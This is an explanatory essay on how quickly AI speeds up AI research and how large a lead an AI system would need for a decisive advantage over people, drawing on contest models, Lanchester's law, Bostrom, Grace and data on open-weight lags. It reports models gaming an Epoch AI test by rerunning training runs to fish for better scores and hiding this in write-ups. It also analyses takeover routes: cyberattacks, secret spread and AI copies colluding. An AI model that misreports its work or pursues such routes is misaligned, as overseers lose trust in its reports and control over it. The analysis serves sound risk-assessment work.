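Figures on programming suggest that compute may already be holding researchers back. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies each researcher's total output at least doubled. In a standard economic model, someone who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code would produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much overall. If AI sped up progress by only about 60%, as METR's figures imply, much of the extra output did not lead to better models. The comparison is loose, because the two estimates cover different periods and the extra code may be longer or worse. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

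### OpenAI's research tasks

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own research, also reports that AI does a great deal of the work while people still direct it. By mid-August 2026, the company's researchers used 3.1 days of agent labour for every day of human labour. Before June, they had used less agent labour than human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

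High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects compute to become more of a constraint as other obstacles disappear.

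The agents perform unevenly, according to the company's November figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. If every project needs both kinds of work, writing that code limits the speed of the whole project, which is consistent with Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

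Success rates on delegated tasks can hide progress, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and hand over harder ones as they learn to trust the agents. In the September data, another AI assessed whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably include much of the work that needs judgement.

### Inventing a training method

Both companies' data concern people and AI working together. Epoch AI tested whether an agent could carry out a research project alone, from the idea to the final result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. It then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which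 a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains due to chance, and even that gain seemed to come from methods already available to Sol.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then barely mentioned them in its write-up. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which could become the slowest part of the work.

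The test sets a high standard because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too, and nobody gave human researchers the same task and budget for comparison. The test also covers only one invention. The result counts against the idea that AI can already run the feedback loop by itself, but it is compatible with METR's finding that AI speeds up teams of people.

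Newer models did better, but the gain is less impressive because they seemed to know the human method already. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, apparently from memory of its training data, and didn't acknowledge the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. Both fell short of the original result, so they had trouble making a known idea work, not just coming up with good ones.

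## How large a lead would a decisive advantage require?

An AI system's power over people depends on how strong it is compared with whoever opposes it. A system that could outthink everyone alive would still have little power if a slightly better system guarded everything it wanted. Economists have a standard formula for how much a lead is worth. If two sides have strengths *x* and *y*, the contest success function that Gordon Tullock made popular gives the first side's chance of winning:

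$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

The exponent *m* measures how decisive the contest is. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their strength. At *m* = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. At much higher values, the stronger side nearly always wins.

| Value of *m* | Chance of winning with 1.5 times the opponent's strength | Lead needed for a 99% chance |
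|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | about 2,100 to 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 99 to 1 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.6 to 1 |

The value of *m* depends on how strength is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a strength score that predicts win rates when *m* is 1. If strength is measured by compute instead, *m* is about 0.6 for chess programs and 1.25 for Hex programs. Nobody has measured *m* for a struggle between people and an AI system, so any claim that a particular lead would be enough relies on a guess about its value.

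Military history suggests what changes *m*. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that trenches and machine guns made the Western Front of the First World War indecisive, because a stronger army gained little ground. In the Second World War, tanks and aircraft let the stronger side break through. Luck, fortifications and the option of retreat all lower *m*. Repetition raises it, because playing best of five instead of a single game roughly squares the favourite's odds, which has the same effect as doubling *m*.

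A decisive contest favours the side that is stronger overall, which may not be the more intelligent one. Suppose strength is skill multiplied by resources, and an AI has five times its opponents' skill but a tenth of their resources. It is then half as strong as they are. It would win a third of the time in a chaotic conflict, where *m* is 1, but only 3% of the time in a more decisive one, where *m* is 5.

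### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in battle. He assumed that every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If the sides have *A* and *B* soldiers, who disable enemies at rates *a* and *b*, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB \qquad\qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

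Throughout the battle, *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant, so a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. A force facing ten times its own number therefore needs a hundredfold advantage in quality to be evenly matched. If the soldiers are equally good, an army of 1,000 destroys an army of 100 and has 995 soldiers left.

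This square law makes numbers very valuable to an AI that can copy itself. Ten times as many drones with equally good pilots have a hundred times the fighting strength. Matching that without more drones would take pilots a hundred times as effective. But copies of the AI don't add to its fighting numbers until someone builds drones for them to fly, so the square law puts an AI with few machines at a large disadvantage.

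The square law fails when soldiers can't all fight at once, as in a narrow pass, or when they fire blindly into an area. Strength is then proportional to numbers, and a tenfold advantage in quality makes up for ten-to-one odds. Real armies also retreat or surrender long before they lose every soldier. American losses on Iwo Jima fit the law well, but detailed records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes fit it poorly.

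The weaker side can also avoid facing the whole enemy at once. Lanchester's example was Admiral Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a single battle, the British would have had a strength of 40² = 1,600 against 46² = 2,116. Nelson planned to cut the enemy line in two, with 32 ships attacking one half while 8 held off the other. This would have given the British 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058, a narrow lead with no change in ships or crews.

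Hacking doesn't fit the model. A program that exploits a flaw can spread to thousands of machines, and adding more machines with the same flaw doesn't help the defence.

The Spanish conquest of Peru shows how much a small force can gain by avoiding open battle. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro had 168 men, and the Inca emperor Atahualpa had an army of perhaps 40,000 camped nearby. Under the square law, Pizarro's men would have had to be more than 50,000 times as effective as Atahualpa's to win an open battle. Pizarro invited the emperor to a meeting in a town square, ambushed his mostly unarmed attendants with horses and guns, and took him prisoner. The wider conquest took decades and relied on an Inca civil war, European diseases and many local allies.

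Some famous conquests are evidence that a modest lead in weapons can bring control over a much larger society, provided the attacker chooses the moment and finds people willing to help. But they are a biased sample because they leave out failures. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four members of his expedition are known to have reached Mexico.

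### Bostrom's race between projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared the leading project's head start with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, rivals usually followed within a few months to a few years. The leader would therefore probably finish a takeoff lasting days before anyone else began, whereas several projects would probably go through a takeoff lasting decades together. A takeoff of months or years could have either outcome.

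Bostrom's comparison can be expressed as a ratio. If strength doubles every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader is stronger by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

The table assumes a lag of four months.

| Time for strength to double | Leader's strength relative to the rival's | Leader's chance if *m* = 1 | Leader's chance if *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (world economy growing 3% a year) | 1.01 | 50% | 51% |
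| 1 year | 1.26 | 56% | 76% |
| 4 months | 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 1 month | 16 | 94% | over 99.99% |

A four-month lead gives almost no advantage in an ordinary economy but a large one if AI improves itself quickly. So even if each step in capability stays expensive, it matters how much AI speeds up AI research.

A leader also has to be willing to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it didn't gain control over all its rivals. The Soviet Union even blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Bostrom thought that human leaders hold back because they fear losses, doubt their own plans and need other people to carry them out, and that an AI might have fewer such inhibitions. However, the United States also lacked the means, since it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946.

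### Grace's objections

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether a lead in intelligence would outweigh other advantages even in the long run. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people may not grant these to AI systems. Grace says arguments about AI takeover tend to combine two claims, and knows of no good reason to believe either. The first is that an agent with more control than its rival now will keep increasing its share. The second is that a more intelligent agent will gain on a rival that has more of everything else.

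The contest function shows when the first claim is true. Suppose two sides compete repeatedly and the winner of each round adds the same prize to its strength. If *m* is 1, a side with 60% of the total strength wins 60% of the prizes, so on average its share stays the same. If *m* is above 1, the stronger side's share tends to grow until it has nearly all the strength. If *m* is below 1, the two shares tend to become equal. A small lead can grow into a very large one, but only in contests that are decisive enough and whose prizes make the winner stronger.

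Grace also argues that people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann's help. We shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than such a project, and an AI twice as clever as anyone else would mostly use the same technology as everyone else. If it sells its work, the knowledge spreads to its customers and the money goes to its owners.

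This is a strong objection to takeover by a single, slightly superhuman system, but a much weaker one against a company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters. A group of systems with slightly more ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Grace makes an exception for problems that may be too hard for any person to solve. Adding people wouldn't help with those, so the first AI to solve one would surpass all of humanity at once. Some of the mathematics of 2026 comes close to this, although people guided the work.

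Grace also argues that the usual case for expecting AI to take over would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that many people don't share and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't taken control of the world. An obvious reply is that a corporation needs thousands of employees who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police. Grace accepts that this might explain the difference, but says that the case about AI should then be explicitly based on it. If AI is less constrained because it doesn't need such employees, keeping people in jobs where they can refuse orders becomes an important safeguard.

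### Turning a small lead into a large one

A leader's relative advantage stays the same if its competitor grows at the same rate, and widens only if the leader grows faster. If two companies start out equally strong, and one doubles its strength every year while the other grows by 50%, the first will be 4.2 times as strong after five years. An AI company might outgrow its rivals by using its best models for its own research before selling them. But rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff and train on the leader's outputs, which lets them grow faster than they could alone.

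A leader may also gain from using a new capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

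Anthropic used its head start for defence. An attacker with the same lead could have exploited thousands of software flaws that nobody else knew about. Such an advantage doesn't last, because victims notice attacks and repair their software. The attacker would therefore have only a few months to turn access to computers into lasting control.

A leader can also choose where to compete, as Nelson and Pizarro did. An AI that is excellent at hacking and poor at running factories would benefit from moving a conflict to software. People can do the same. An amateur beat the Go program KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged. The advantage goes to whoever better understands the other side's weaknesses. An AI can study a vast written record of human behaviour, and people can examine a captured copy of an AI as often as they like.

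### Buildings, people and nuclear weapons

AI runs on chips in data centres that depend on power lines and cooling. Stewart reports Epoch AI's finding that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American and Chinese governments could therefore shut down most of it if they acted in time. The concentration is also dangerous, because a group that controlled the American data centres would leave everyone else with much less computing power for defence.

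A takeover also needs people, at least until robots can do their work. Soldiers have to obey, engineers have to keep power stations running, and officials have to treat orders as legitimate. An AI system could pay, deceive or persuade them, but if a plan needs hundreds of people, any of them might report it.

Nuclear weapons make it very hard to win by force. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and an attacker can destroy each one with 99% reliability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require 99.99% reliability for each warhead. Missile submarines are especially hard to find, so a country far behind in technology can still inflict terrible damage.

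Nuclear weapons are a strong defence against open conquest, but this protection has gaps. The attempts might not be independent, since one flaw in a command system could disable many warheads at once. Leaders would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons against a company slowly gaining influence through contracts and elections, and the weapons are a weak defence if nobody recognises a takeover in time. Threats also work only on an opponent with something to lose. An AI with its data centres in major cities has plenty to lose, but one that had spread secretly to many countries might offer no clear target.

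### Can cheap models catch up?

Rivals with similar AI could be the most general defence, since they can look for flaws, check suspicious messages and design countermeasures. This defence would work best if the leader's advantage shrank over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns to compute will shrink it.

Their model compares a leader, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year, with a developer of "meek" models who spends $1,000 on each one. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. Each model's loss, its error in predicting text, follows a version of the 2022 scaling law:

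$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

With both starting from a $1,000 training run of about 10²⁰ calculations, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending on a training run | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's relative advantage in compute keeps growing. Both models are approaching the minimum loss of 1.7, and the leader gets close to it first. In the final row, a single training run costs about as much as the world economy produces in a year, so the leader would have to slow down long before then.

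Users who only want to run a model should catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Under the scaling law, a model ten times as large corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. Price data supported this prediction, since models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best available, but data on models of a fixed size were inconclusive.

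A small gap in loss can mean a large difference in ability. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn its rules to predict them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's November 2026 post gave losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That gap of 0.08 is about the same as the ten-year gap in the table, although OpenAI measured loss on different text. The result also depends on loss having a minimum, because diminishing returns alone don't let the follower catch up. If returns were truly logarithmic, a score would have no upper limit, and the leader's lead in points would grow every year for as long as its spending grew faster than the follower's.

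Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the first study, made this qualification precise in 2026. They proved that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. Without an upper limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks can't exceed 100%, so models trained with less compute eventually catch up. Elo-like ratings and time horizons may have no upper limit, so the leader could stay ahead indefinitely on those measures.

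The same ability can fall into either group. A budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer helps anyone win against people, but it still helps against other computers, since a supercomputer beats a phone. Cheap models will eventually be good enough for defenders who need AI only to stop attacks of a fixed difficulty, but defenders who need to match the leader's newest attacks may never catch up. Gundlach and colleagues had already allowed for this exception, noting that competitors look for situations their opponents don't know, and that a tiny difference in speed decides a running race.

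### How far behind are open models?

The best available measure of how quickly capabilities spread is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good unreleased models earlier, so the true lag could be longer.

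Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

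These figures support part of the argument about meek models. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored within 2 points of it on the index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. A large advantage in compute evidently didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long.

However, the lag shows little sign of shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The test is also imperfect, because the companies behind the best open models spend far more than $1,000 and increase their budgets too. Their staying a few months behind doesn't show that a follower with little money could do the same.

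Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) converts open models' 4.4-month lag behind closed models into a 1.74-fold gap in the length of tasks they can complete. If this ratio measured strength in a contest, the closed model would win 64% of the time with *m* at 1 and 94% with *m* at 5. Task length isn't fighting strength, so the calculation shows only that a gap of a few months can be minor or overwhelming, depending on the contest.

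In cyberattacks, the same gap in scores can have different consequences. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models released in the first half of 2026 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate, for GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months. One of AISI's hardest tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the valuable data are behind step 32, a model that usually stops at step 11 is almost useless to a thief, even if its average score is close to the leader's. A small improvement that gets it past the point where it stalls could make it dangerous.

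### Does similar AI protect the defender?

A defender with equally good AI can still lose because repairs take longer than attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used this code to work out the original flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had already fixed every flaw, and its users were vulnerable only because the update hadn't reached them yet.

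This delay is worse for institutions that can't change their software quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open models who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. But the same article reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

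In October 2026 so many serious software flaws became public that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes overstretched emergency teams but also sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. If so, wide access to AI could make life more dangerous for some years even if it eventually favours defence.

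Thousands of criminals with hacking tools can do great damage without any of them gaining a decisive advantage, such as control of a country. Wide access makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more people the means to cause harm, so the best policy depends partly on which danger is greater.

### If the rivals act together

Protection through rivalry depends on AI systems opposing each other. Suppose people and the AI tools they can trust have a combined strength of 5, and ten other AI systems have a strength of 1 each. If *m* is 5, any one of the ten has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of defeating the people. If all ten act together, they are twice as strong as the people and win 97% of the time, even if none of them has become more capable.

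AI systems have some reasons to cooperate that human rivals lack. Many are copies of one model, with the same training and the same hidden flaws, so the AI guarding a network might share the goals of the one attacking it. Models from different companies may also be alike if one was trained on another's outputs. Identical copies might make the same choice without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do.

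Such an alliance is also harder because different owners give their systems conflicting instructions, can read their messages and will reward a system that exposes a plot. An AI system also has little reason to trust a partner that might betray it after they win. A company could strengthen these obstacles by using models from several developers to check each other and by limiting how they communicate. Fogelson and colleagues observe that the average system's loyalty matters most when the loyal systems in a population can pool their efforts against a threat, but that safety depends on the least loyal system when a single one can cause a catastrophe.

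Rivals can act together against someone weaker without sharing goals. European powers competed fiercely in the late nineteenth century, but at a conference in Berlin in 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African rulers present. By 1914 they controlled about 90% of the continent. Their rivalry kept any one of them from dominating Europe but did very little to protect Africans. AI systems that kept each other in check might similarly lose less by dividing what people own than by fighting over it. Rivalry between AI systems therefore protects people only if people keep enough power to be worth having as allies, or if some of the strongest systems are reliably on their side.
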